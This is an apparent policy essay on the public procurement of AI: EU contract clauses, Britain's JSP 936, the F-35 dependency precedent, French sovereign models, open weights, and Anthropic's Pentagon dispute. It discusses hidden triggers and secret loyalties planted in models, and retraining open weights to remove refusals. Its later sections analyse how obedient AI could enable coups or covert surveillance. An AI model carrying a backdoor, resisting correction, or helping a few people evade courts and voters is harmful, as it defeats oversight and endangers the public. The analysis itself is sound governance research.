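Civilian regulators will be able to demand a provider's documentation and training data, and its source code if other ways of checking the system have failed. Under the Chinese bank rules, by contrast, suppliers apparently had to file source code before anyone had found a problem.

#### Contract clauses with real audit rights

Public buyers can put similar duties into their contracts without waiting for the AI Act. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) repeat Article 14's list of abilities almost word for word. The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission describes them as a working document that doesn't reflect its official position.

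The strongest terms cover audits. A buyer may audit the supplier once a calendar year, and again after any substantial modification of the system. The supplier must provide all the information the buyer requires, make its staff available for interviews and open its premises. The buyer can bring in an independent auditor and publish the conclusions. A supplier that doesn't fix the defects an audit finds by a reasonable deadline is in default. The buyer always pays for the auditor, and also pays a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs unless the audit finds that the supplier broke the terms.

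The standard rules for American civilian agencies give them much less than the European terms would. Agencies can test a product, and the rules protect their right to share findings internally. Under the European terms, an auditor could interview the engineers who trained the report-ranking model in the earlier example, and the public could read her conclusions.

An optional clause goes further and requires the supplier to help explain an individual decision and to hand over the information needed to do so, including source code and data sets. The public body may share this information with the person affected as far as necessary. A citizen who lost a benefit could then have an expert examine how the system reached its output, although the expert might not find a clear answer if the system is a large neural network.

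Under other terms, the supplier carries out its own conformity assessment and judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable. The clauses require testing against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, but the annex for accuracy contains only an instruction to describe the required levels.

Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "an empty shell". He expects most public bodies to lack the expertise to fill in the annexes and to accept whatever terms the supplier proposes or a future technical standard sets. The few buyers with enough expertise would probably have written similar terms anyway. He would prefer an independent authority to approve AI purchases and certify the standards behind them.

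In 2023, he also expected most purchases to use a lighter version of the clauses for AI that isn't high-risk. According to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, only the high-risk version has the detailed audit terms.

An experiment with parliamentary questions shows how much depends on what goes into the blank annexes. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) used a version of GPT-4 to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared the results across eight configurations and with human labels. Excluding disputed questions raised the reported accuracy, and changing the procedure for extracting a confidence score changed how many answers the system flagged for human review.

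Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model labels 1,020 of 1,200 questions correctly, or 85%, but gets only 120 of the 200 disputed questions right. If the supplier excludes the disputed questions, the score rises to 900 out of 1,000, which meets a 90% threshold although the model hasn't improved. A contract that specifies the threshold but not how to treat disputed questions lets the supplier choose between the two scores. The same researchers found that Britain, like the EU, expects testing but leaves important choices about measures and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies.

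The European clauses do little to stop a supplier from cutting off its system. The supplier must not suspend its duties over a dispute about the audit fee, and it must protect the system from "unauthorised third parties", but that term does not cover a supplier that hosts the model and installs the updates. The Commission evidently worried more about public bodies misusing or misunderstanding AI than about them losing access to it.

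### The United Kingdom: strict on evidence, softer on access

The British armed forces follow JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It requires "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context, so it is about as flexible as the American standard. But while the Pentagon's directive applies only to weapon systems, JSP 936 covers much more, including software that proposes courses of action to commanders and language models in personnel systems. It exempts low-risk office tools and ordinary search engines.

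The approval a project needs depends on its ethical risk, which officials rate on five levels. The part of the ministry that runs the project can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee, and more serious ones go to a top civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. A planning tool could therefore need approval from the top of the ministry, whereas in the United States the software used in a strike does not need senior review if an operator selects the target. Officials must also halt a system safely if its ethical risks become unacceptable.

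The ministry accepts that it can be difficult or impossible to explain how a machine learning system reached an individual decision, and concludes that what matters is "the effectiveness and performance of these systems". Testing therefore has to make up for the missing explanation. This is reasonable for a system that sorts thousands of images, because users can judge from its error rate how far to trust it. It is less satisfying after a single disastrous strike, when an investigator wants to know why the system selected that building.

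JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice. Project teams must require suppliers to show they are competent for the task and to justify their confidence in any third-party software they build on. The origin of all training and test data must be recorded, partly so that the ministry can detect weaknesses planted by an adversary. These requirements would reduce, but not eliminate, the hidden-trigger risk that troubled the American courts.

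The terms that would let the ministry keep a system running are only recommendations. Teams should consider including access to data, algorithms and models in contracts, and should check whether foreign export controls would take away the ministry's "Freedom of Action to maintain, modify, upgrade and operate the AI". A supplier may therefore have to prove a great deal about its model without having to give the ministry a copy.

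*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief by Di Cooke for the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the contracts do not yet meet even these recommendations. The ministry's standard conditions cover patents, designs and technical documents, but not training data or model weights. Access to them therefore depends on the supplier's cooperation, which the ministry would not have if the supplier refused or went bankrupt.

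Cooke proposes escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the weights and training data and releases them to the ministry if the supplier fails or denies access. She would also require minimum notice periods and a named successor to take over. Escrow would protect the supplier's secrets better than giving the ministry the weights at the start. But the copy would need refreshing after every update, and the ministry would need computers and staff ready to run it.

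JSP 936 also takes time to put into practice. Its cover note calls it in many ways an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. According to Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, a newer handbook gives suppliers templates for model cards and for system cards, which describe the whole system around a model. The ministry has also begun testing models under realistic and hostile conditions, but CSIS describes the testing facility as a pilot that has not been made permanent. Meanwhile, a new fast-track process aims to award contracts for software and AI in three months. Contracts worth more than £20 million used to take an average of 6.5 years. Unless testing speeds up too, the ministry could choose suppliers well before it has the evidence that JSP 936 requires.

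### Buying from abroad: the F-35 precedent

A country that buys military AI from abroad has to consider what the vendor might do and what the vendor's government might order it to do. European governments have already faced this question with the F-35, an American fighter that many of them fly or have ordered. After the United States paused military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing some intelligence with it in March 2025, European politicians and commentators asked whether Washington could remotely disable the F-35s it had sold to allies.

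The Pentagon's F-35 programme office denied that the aircraft has a "kill switch", and no public evidence shows that one exists. But the United States could weaken a customer's fleet without one. The aircraft need American spare parts and software updates. They also need mission data files to identify enemy radars and other threats, and these files come largely from laboratories in the United States. If these supplies were cut off, a fleet could keep flying for a time, but fewer aircraft would be ready each month and their pilots would be in more danger from new air defences.

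A vendor can withdraw an AI model in its cloud more easily than a fighter jet, because it can close the customer's account. A model on the buyer's own servers is more like the F-35. It keeps working after a dispute, but the buyer loses updates and gradually falls behind opponents with newer models. Export controls could block those updates even if the vendor wanted to send them.

The American rule against vendor interference covers only systems that American personnel depend on, so it doesn't protect allies. A European ministry that buys the same model would have to negotiate its own protection with the vendor, and no contract with a company can bind the American government.

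Foreign suppliers also build their own assumptions about human control into their systems. The Cove argues that Australian commanders deployed with partners in practice follow whatever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool. If that tool shows a recommendation for 90 seconds, an Australian rule requiring a longer review is of little use unless someone can change the software. In Britain, JSP 936 requires a senior officer responsible for AI to be satisfied that foreign-built AI meets British policy, though how well that officer can check depends on what the supplier discloses.

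### France and the sovereign alternative

France has chosen to buy from a French company and run the models itself. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Paris-based Mistral AI. *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026) reports that the models will run on "France's own infrastructure" and that Mistral will retrain them on defence data. The ministry's AI agency oversees the agreement. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* describes a package of models, assistants, document tools and custom agents. Under such an arrangement, neither an American company nor the American government could simply switch the service off.

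In June the French Ministry of the Armed Forces declared defence AI an essential security interest, a status the minister, Catherine Vautrin, compared to that of nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography. The declaration covers AI in systems that allow the use or suppression of force. *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026) states that the ministry must be sovereign in designing and operating its systems and must control the dependencies it accepts. The status also lets the ministry use exceptional purchasing procedures under EU law, and Vautrin expects some delays to shrink from months to weeks. The announcement mentions no new audit or testing duty.

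The ministry doesn't want to depend on one French supplier either. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that its procurement agency is reviewing contract clauses to force suppliers to use open architectures, so that start-ups and the ministry's AI agency can add their own software. France also plans an AI command platform called Arcadia to rival the American Maven system. La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026) describes several companies competing for the work.

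Arcadia shows how hard it is to share sovereignty. Paris sought European money for the programme but failed to get it, partly because the project seemed too French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026). Smaller countries can't all build their own models. Luxembourg signed a partnership with Mistral in April 2026 that includes a contract for the country's armed forces, according to Mistral AI's *Government of Luxembourg integrates AI solutions across government operations* (2026). Luxembourg may trust France more than the United States, but Mistral is still a foreign vendor.

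A domestic vendor can refuse its government too. Anthropic is an American company, and its dispute with the Pentagon was over contract terms that a French company could also reject. Buying from a domestic vendor removes a foreign government's possible control over the system, but the vendor may still have control unless the state can run and repair the system alone. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for the British industry group techUK, argues that sovereignty depends on whether a country can independently verify what a system does, as well as on where it runs.

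### What a buyer gets from open weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models seem to offer sovereignty to countries without an AI industry. The buyer has a working copy from the first day, so it needs no escrow. The developer can't disable or alter that copy. If relations break down, the buyer can keep running the version it has tested for as long as it likes, provided it has enough suitable chips, which may come from abroad.

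Open weights also make testing easier. A ministry can run any test that needs access to the weights without asking the developer's permission. Universities and other governments can examine the same model, giving it wider scrutiny than most closed models get, and may find faults the ministry missed.

A government that uses an open-weight model still can't tell from the weights why the model gives a particular answer. Developers often publish the weights without the full training data, so an auditor may not be able to trace a bias to its source. A hidden trigger phrase is nearly as hard to find in a downloaded model as in one supplied by a vendor under contract. A country that replaces an American cloud service with a Chinese or French open-weight model no longer risks having the provider shut it off, but it still has to trust the people who trained the model.

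Outside scrutiny may also end when the army adapts the model. Under JSP 936, a model developed with classified data must be classified at least as highly as that data. If a British unit retrained a public model on secret intelligence reports, researchers could still test the public version but not the unit's version, which might behave quite differently.

The developer also can't restrain a buyer who holds the weights. It may attach a licence that forbids surveillance or weapons work, but it can't see the buyer's requests, and the buyer can retrain the model to stop refusing them. This gives a ministry the independence it wants from foreign suppliers, but it would give the same independence to a security service that wanted to compile files on the government's opponents. In the EU, the AI Act wouldn't apply if the service used the system exclusively for national security.

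## Whether purchase requirements change what developers build

A government that holds a model's weights can retrain the model itself if it has the engineers, but one that buys a closed model has to get the developer to make the changes. Purchase requirements can therefore improve closed models only if developers respond by changing the system as well as the documents that describe it.

There is little public evidence on how AI developers respond to purchase requirements. There is more from green buildings, cloud security and software for people with disabilities, where American governments have used such requirements long enough to see their effects.

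### Five ways a buyer can move a market

The simplest way for an agency to meet a purchase requirement is to choose among existing products. Suppose three vendors offer a model and only one keeps complete logs. An agency that requires logs buys from that vendor, so every model it uses now has them, but no developer has changed its product. To show that the requirement affected design, someone would have to find that one of the losing vendors added logging before the next competition.

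A buyer can also pay for a special version, create a standard that others adopt, fund research or threaten to exclude a vendor. Each route needs different evidence:

| Route | How it could change products | Evidence of a change in design | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among products | Losing vendors copy what won | A vendor's product differs before and after it lost | The winner meets the requirement |
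| Paying for a special version | The developer adapts a model for the state | The government and commercial versions behave differently in the same tests | The version has its own name and contract |
| Creating a standard | Suppliers learn to meet it and sell the result to everyone | Private customers get the feature sooner than similar customers elsewhere | Vendors publish more certificates |
| Funding research | Public money pays for methods that companies would neglect | A product on sale uses the method | A laboratory wins a grant or publishes a paper |
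| Threatening exclusion | Vendors alter products to keep their access | A product changes after the threat, for no other apparent reason | A vendor signs the contract term |

Comparing products from before and after a government sets a purchase requirement can mislead, because developers release new models every few months and banks and hospitals also ask for logs and access controls. A researcher could attribute a feature to the government's requirement when commercial customers had already paid for it.

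Congress has deliberately limited how much agencies design for themselves by requiring them, since 1994, to buy commercial products wherever practicable. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four trade associations filed in support of Anthropic, quotes a Senate report saying the aim was to avoid research costs, shorten delays and "reduce the need for detailed design specifications". Trump's NSPM-11 similarly directs national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and lets them build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. Agencies that follow this policy get new models quickly but mostly accept the design that other customers wanted.

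Vendors willing to redesign also need to know what to build. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) tested the rules of the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway, one of its routes for buying software, against a set of scenarios. The rules consistently supported modular design and general cybersecurity, but gave weak direction or none on managing training data, tracing how a model was developed, deciding when to retrain it, and handling performance that drifts over time. Several of those gaps concern correction, which is half of what the White House means by controllability.

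*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) finds a similar gap in civilian purchasing. Principles of human oversight are usually general and leave designers to work out how people will interact with the system. Public bodies, however, rely mainly on the purchasing process to define what a system must do. Nobody specifies the interface if the contract leaves it to the designer and the designer builds only what the contract lists.

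### What the Pentagon's money can buy

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or up to $25 million a quarter if spread evenly. The leverage this gives the Pentagon depends on Anthropic's revenue. For illustration, assume Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion in 2025 and $17 billion a year later.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
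|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue (assumed) | $1.4 billion | $17 billion |
| Quarterly share of the $200 million ceiling | $25 million | $25 million |
| Ceiling as a share of revenue | 1.8% | 0.15% |

The last column is also hypothetical because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic by the third quarter of 2026. It still shows how quickly a large contract can become small relative to a fast-growing company's business.

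The percentages also give a rough break-even point. Suppose the Pentagon demands a change that Anthropic can make only in the model it sells to everyone, and Anthropic loses 1% of its revenue because some commercial customers dislike it. At the 2025 revenue level, the loss is $14 million a quarter, which is less than the Pentagon would pay. At the 2026 level, it is $170 million, almost seven times that payment.

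This calculation uses revenue, though a company would look at profit, and it counts the full ceiling, which the Pentagon may not spend. It also omits other government business, such as sales through Palantir and an August 2025 agreement to offer Claude to all three branches of government. A company might also accept a poor deal for the prestige, or because its executives want to help the armed forces. But unless these factors make a very large difference, the Pentagon has little financial leverage over how a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue designs a general-purpose model. It has more leverage over a separate government version, since no commercial customer has to use it and the developer only needs to recover the extra cost.

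Specialist arms makers, by contrast, depend on the state. A company that makes missile seekers can't replace a lost Pentagon contract with civilian sales, and it needs government permission to sell abroad. If it earns, say, 90% of its revenue from the state, it will accept almost any design requirement that leaves the contract profitable. The engineering rules in Directive 3000.09 therefore affect design more than the same words would in a contract for a language model. But a dependent supplier can still look for the cheapest design that qualifies, which could mean adding an approval step to an otherwise autonomous drone. The Altius may have such a step.

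Exclusion can cost a company much more than it would earn from the Pentagon's own purchases. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures against it could cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100%. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Even a 10% chance of losing $2 billion is an expected loss of $200 million, which is the most the agreement could bring in.

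Most of that loss would come from other companies. A contractor barred from using Claude in its Pentagon work might find it simpler to stop using Claude altogether, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with the company.

The company made the estimate while trying to persuade a judge, and assumed that all the restrictions would stand. Judge Lin has since struck down the broadest ones. A $2 billion loss would be painful but not ruinous for a company with the assumed revenue of $17 billion a quarter. A smaller developer that sells mainly to defence contractors would have much more reason to give in.

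### Green buildings in California

The best-measured precedent comes from cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014, *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*). LEED is a private certification that awards points for measures ranging from installing bicycle racks to cleaning up a polluted site. The city rules did not apply to private developers, so any increase in private LEED buildings would be a side effect of public purchasing.

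Simcoe and Toffel used data on 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities with such rules tended to be larger, richer and greener, so comparing them directly with other cities would have been unfair. The researchers therefore matched 26 cities with rules to 180 others of similar size and with a similar share of Toyota Priuses among their cars, a sign of how much residents cared about the environment. They also matched 80 neighbours of cities with rules to 291 other cities.

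| Compared with matched cities | Private buildings registered for LEED | Professionals accredited in LEED |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a purchasing rule | About 30% more | 22% more, on weaker evidence |
| Neighbouring cities without one | 12% more | 10% more |

The neighbouring cities had adopted no such rule, so their increase is unlikely to have come from officials favouring green projects when issuing permits.

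Simcoe and Toffel's preferred explanation is that the rules broke a deadlock. Architects and builders had little reason to learn the LEED standard until clients wanted it, and clients hesitated while few architects knew how to meet it. Public buildings guaranteed some work for anyone who qualified. The effect was no larger in greener cities, which counts against the idea that the rules merely drew attention to LEED.

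The results were weaker when Simcoe and Toffel followed the same cities before and after a rule. The increase in the cities that adopted the rule was no longer statistically significant. The increase in neighbouring cities remained significant, but accreditation there had begun to rise faster before the rules took effect. Registering a building only declares an intention to certify it, and the evidence on whether certified buildings cost less to run is mixed. The study is therefore stronger evidence that private builders adopted a standard than that their buildings performed better.

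A comparable deadlock may exist in AI testing. Few engineers specialise in auditing models for outside customers, and few customers demand audits while auditors are hard to find. An agency that paid for independent audits of every important model could create a profession of auditors, whom banks and hospitals could then hire. This would improve inspectability even if the agency's contracts were too small to influence a developer directly.

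But Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results where the government buys a small share of the market, where buyers gain little directly, or where standards are already mature. Governments pay for about 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, a share that only munitions exceed. The Pentagon's share of a leading AI developer's revenue can be far smaller. Private customers would benefit from some controllability features, such as reliable logs, but few need an abort command that works when an enemy jams the radio. The third warning does not apply, because standards for controllable AI are not mature. But American agencies have no agreed pass mark to put in a contract, whereas California's cities could name an existing standard.

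Simcoe and Toffel note that a sharp pass mark may also encourage suppliers to build products that only just meet it, including some that would otherwise have been better. If a contract accepted any model that stopped within ten seconds, a developer would have no reward for making it stop in one second.

### Cloud security: approval without a full inspection

Cloud services are a closer comparison to AI, because in both cases the government depends on systems that companies run and that outsiders find hard to examine. The White House created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, FedRAMP, in 2011. The programme reviews a cloud service's security once so that every agency can rely on the result.

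FedRAMP authorisations rose by 60% from 2019 to 2023, and nearly 65% of them were for software services, according to Security Boulevard's *GAO report details FedRAMP ATO challenges and costs* (2024). FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds* reports cost estimates ranging from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. Companies that sought authorisation evidently thought the federal market was worth the expense. The figures don't separate spending on safer products from spending on documents.

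A ProPublica investigation describes a federal review of a product that was hard to inspect. In 2020, FedRAMP's staff began reviewing GCC High, a version of Microsoft's cloud software for sensitive government data, and asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. Former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail, but Microsoft never did, even for its email service alone.

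FedRAMP's director ended the review of GCC High in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions. His successor restarted it the next year. The new reviewers got through only two of the product's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the product anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. Agencies could use GCC High during the review, and by then so many relied on it that the staff considered refusal impractical.

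Microsoft disputes much of this. The company told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation, that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, and that its products meet federal security requirements. One of the outside firms that assessed GCC High also said Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams.

People familiar with the technology gave ProPublica a more basic reason for the difficulty. Microsoft had built its cloud services partly on decades-old code, and its engineers had struggled to map them. Amazon and Google had designed their systems for the cloud from the start. An inspection requirement imposed after a system has been designed may therefore be very expensive to meet, which supports Allenhöfer's advice to state demands early. Such a requirement will be even harder to apply to a large neural network, because its developers can't draw an equivalent diagram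 of how it reaches an answer.

Microsoft says it has made "security-first architectural redesign" a priority since 2023. That would be a real change to the product, but FedRAMP may not have caused it. Chinese hackers broke into another version of Microsoft's government cloud that year, which gave the company a strong reason to act regardless of what the reviewers wanted.

The Pentagon and GSA granted Claude a high-level FedRAMP authorisation in June 2025. This authorisation concerns the security of the cloud service and does not show that the model accepts correction or that anyone can explain its answers.

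### Accessibility: strong clauses, weak products

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy and use technology that is accessible to people with disabilities. Government Executive's *Agencies still struggle with online accessibility, GSA says* (2025) reports an official finding that conformance "remains low" 26 years after Congress added the requirement.

GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report* suggests that the rule has more effect on purchasing than on testing or on the technology itself. On a five-point scale, agencies averaged 3.44 for including accessibility in their purchasing, 2.00 for testing and fixing products, and 1.96 for whether the technology met the standard. Fewer than 30% of agencies almost always checked what vendors delivered.

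Software was among the least tested categories. Agencies tested only about 5% of roughly 47,000 programs, and 47% of those tested fully met the standard. If agencies had picked programs at random, a vendor with an inaccessible product would have had about a 95% chance of avoiding a test that year. Describing the product as accessible in a document would cost the vendor much less than fixing it.

The scores come from the agencies themselves, and the conformance figure includes web pages and documents that agencies made, so it doesn't measure vendors alone. GSA also found that agencies with better procedures generally had more accessible technology. But 20 of the 60 agencies scored well on procedures and poorly on results, while only 16 scored well on both.

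A demand for controllable AI could easily follow the same path as accessibility requirements. The contract would require a way to stop the model, the vendor's model card would describe one, and the agency would file the card. Accessibility is also easier to check. A tester can find a missing image description in seconds, but finding out whether a model resists correction in rare situations takes far more work.

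### A model built for the government

Claude Gov is the clearest public example of an AI product that a developer changed for the state. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes the models as built on "direct feedback from our government customers". According to Anthropic, they understand intelligence and defence documents better than its other models, are stronger in certain languages, and "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) quotes Anthropic's head of public sector business calling them "custom-built".

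This changes how the product behaves as well as its paperwork. It also fits the financial argument, since Anthropic could reduce refusals for cleared users without changing the public product. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement how it reduced them. Retraining the weights would be a deeper change than rewriting the system prompt, and harder to undo.

The $200 million agreement can't have been Anthropic's original reason for building Claude Gov, because the Pentagon had been using it since March 2025, four months before the agreement was signed. The prospect of government sales may well have been reason enough, and Anthropic also says it wants to support national security.

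Fewer refusals make a model easier for its user to direct, but they don't make it more corrigible or help an outside auditor. Claude Gov's limited runtime safeguards give the government more independence from the vendor and leave the vendor with less knowledge of how agencies use the model.

Anthropic's announcement gives no figures for refusals. It says the models went through the same safety testing as the company's others, but doesn't mention tests of correction or shutdown. Anthropic may have improved both without announcing it. But the public evidence on Claude Gov supports the view that a state can get a more compliant model, and doesn't show whether it can get a more correctable one.

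### Changes that cost less than retraining

A vendor can often change a model's behaviour with a few sentences in its system prompt. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) examines how the federal rules against ideological bias treat these prompts. Vought's memorandum counts them as part of how a vendor develops a model. It also notes that several parties may add them, including the original developer, the reseller and the organisation that uses the model.

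A developer could respond to the bias rules by adding a paragraph on neutrality to the government's system prompt. This would be a real change if it made the answers more neutral, but the developer could quickly remove the paragraph, and a reseller's own instructions might contradict it. Someone could test for the effect by comparing system prompts from before and after December 2025 and running the same political questions under each.

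A vendor could treat a demand for control the same way, by instructing the model to always stop when an operator tells it to. Even if the model obeyed in every routine test, a buyer would still need to know whether it stops in the middle of a long task, when stopping means failing to finish what it was asked to do.

Other product changes are harder to classify. Anthropic resolved the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the court record doesn't show whether it altered the model, its filters or only its settings. Google reportedly promised to adjust its filters on request, but that isn't evidence that it has changed any.

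### What the threat of exclusion changed

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is an imperfect test of whether threats change products. The company dropped most of its usage restrictions before Hegseth's ultimatum and kept the last two after it, but both decisions concerned contract terms. The court record contains no indication that Anthropic retrained Claude to satisfy the Pentagon during the dispute.

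The threat had a more visible effect on other companies' products. In April, the trade associations in TechNet's brief told the D.C. Circuit that their members had begun re-engineering products to remove Claude. Some members had used it to write code throughout their software and could no longer tell which lines it had produced. Replacing it would take at least six months in some cases. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

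The associations were arguing for Anthropic and had reason to stress the disruption, but such a ban probably did cost contractors something. The government caused these design changes, but they replaced one vendor's model with another's, and the replacement could be harder to correct or inspect than Claude. The brief also warns that technology companies may reconsider whether selling to the government is worth the risk. If the more cautious companies leave, the government will choose from vendors more willing to accept its terms, even though no developer has improved its model.

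OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted forms of the any-lawful-use standard, and the threat against Anthropic may have influenced some of them. Their contracts can't show whether the companies trained their models differently afterwards.

### Paying for research on control

Public research money could produce methods that no single customer would pay for. For example, a way to verify that a model has no hidden trigger would be useful to every government and bank, but each would rather someone else paid for it. Public funding also avoids the problem of small contracts, because a grant can cover an entire research project even if the same amount would be a trivial part of a developer's revenue.

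In section 5(d) of NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to prioritise research on technologies that make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The research is to serve "mission requirements, including constitutional protections". The section sets no deadline, although many of the memorandum's other tasks have deadlines of 90 or 120 days. It names no programme or sum, and under the White House text the work depends on money from Congress. Section 5(d) is therefore evidence that the administration wants this research, but it does not show that anyone has done it.

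Trump also asked agencies to partner with willing companies to help secure the companies' most advanced AI. The partnerships may include joint exercises in which testers attack a model, and security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". This work could reach products faster than grant-funded university research, since the developer's own engineers would take part. But its stated aim is to protect AI from theft and other threats, which is different from making AI easier to correct.

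The research topics that governments fund also matter. An agency could spend its entire research budget on steerability and nothing on tools for outside auditors. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, might fund better methods for finding out why a model acted as it did. Either would count as a change in what developers build only if someone traced a funded method into a model on sale and showed that the model became easier to control. The public record of Claude Gov contains no such link, and the effect of government research money on the controllability of commercial models remains unproven.

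The Pentagon is well placed to collect better evidence. It could give a developer's commercial and government models the same 1,000 requests and count the refusals, then try to stop, correct and retrain both under the same conditions. It could run these tests before and after a new contract requirement, both on these models and on models from developers that had not accepted it. The comparison would help separate the requirement's effect from general progress in AI. The Pentagon tested each version of Claude before installing it, so it may already have some of these results.

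## Whom a controllable system obeys

Claude Gov refuses less often than Anthropic's other models when its users handle classified material. Whether that makes a country safer depends on who gives the model orders and who can hold those people to account for bad ones. Some writers fear that AI which obeys its controller will let a few people take or keep power illegally. Others fear a company or an AI model that can refuse an elected government more.

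Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the first fear in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson works at the research institute Forethought and studies how fast AI may advance and how people could use it to stage a coup, according to the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025). Anthropic's Dario Amodei raised similar worries in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026) reviews in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei published the essay on 26 January 2026, while negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on Claude, so he had a stake in the subject.

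### From obedience to concentrated power

Put together, their argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who wants to seize power, or to break the law on a large scale, needs many people to cooperate.
2. AI will be able to do enough of those people's work.
3. The AI will obey its controller even when an order is unlawful.
4. Few people will control the AI, and they will be able to use it in secret.
5. Courts, legislatures and voters will not stop them in time.

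Davidson and his co-authors support the first step by noting that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out policy. Those people can refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, and legislators got inside and voted within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

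But plenty of soldiers have obeyed criminal orders, and army officers have led many coups themselves. An army that reliably obeyed elected civilians would have prevented those coups. The first step of the argument still holds, because a plan can fail even when most people go along with it. Suppose a plan needs 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or leaking, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses or leaks is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If AI cuts the number of people to three, the chance falls to about 14%. In practice, people's choices aren't independent, since a leader picks loyal people, and a single refusal may not stop the plan. Even so, if a plan needs fewer people, fewer have the chance to object.

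How far AI can replace those people depends on the work. It can already do much of the desk work. In the Army's Maven demonstration, 20 people did targeting that had once taken 2,000. Holding a city still requires people to stand at checkpoints and make arrests. Amodei imagines that "a swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones" could eventually replace them, which UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* lists among the more troubling ideas in his essay. No country is known to have anything like it, and building, fuelling and repairing such a swarm would take thousands of workers who could object. The second step is therefore much better supported for illegal surveillance than for a coup.

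Developers train models to refuse some requests, which casts some doubt on the third step. An AI workforce might even be harder to corrupt than a human one, because a ruler can replace a clerk who refuses an order, but if a model refuses, every copy of it is likely to refuse too. However, a ruler who holds the weights can change all the copies with one round of retraining. Davidson and his co-authors warn of AI workforces that are loyal only to the head of an institution. They also describe secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve him while it appears to serve everyone. This is a version of the hidden trigger that the Pentagon feared in Claude.

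Nobody can yet guarantee that an advanced AI system will obey anyone, which is another reason to doubt the third step. A leader who gave AI enough authority to take over a country would have to trust it to return control to him. That risk might deter a careful leader, but it would not protect the public from a reckless one, who could lose control of the system during the takeover.

On the fourth step, governments do not normally let a few people control all their AI. Agencies compete, system administrators see what runs on their machines, and the Pentagon has agreements with eight AI companies. Buying from several vendors protects a government against a secret loyalty in one vendor's model, because the other models could help expose it. It offers much less protection against the buyer. If one office gives orders to all eight companies' models and none of them refuses, that office controls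 them all. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend both that armed forces buy from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Amodei similarly worries that a handful of people could run an army of drones without needing anyone else to carry out their orders.

Recent American events count against the fifth step. A federal judge blocked the government-wide ban on Anthropic's products, and the opposition won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. But courts and voters can respond only to what they know about. A coup would be obvious within a day, while a secret programme that used purchased data to compile files on the government's opponents might run for years and could help the government win the elections meant to check it.

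The argument is therefore at its most convincing for abuses much smaller than a coup, such as illegal surveillance.

### The case for leaving decisions to elected officials

Those on the other side also fear unaccountable power. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that it can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He thinks the people most accountable to the American public, not profit-seeking corporations, should set the terms of war. His institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government before the D.C. Circuit.

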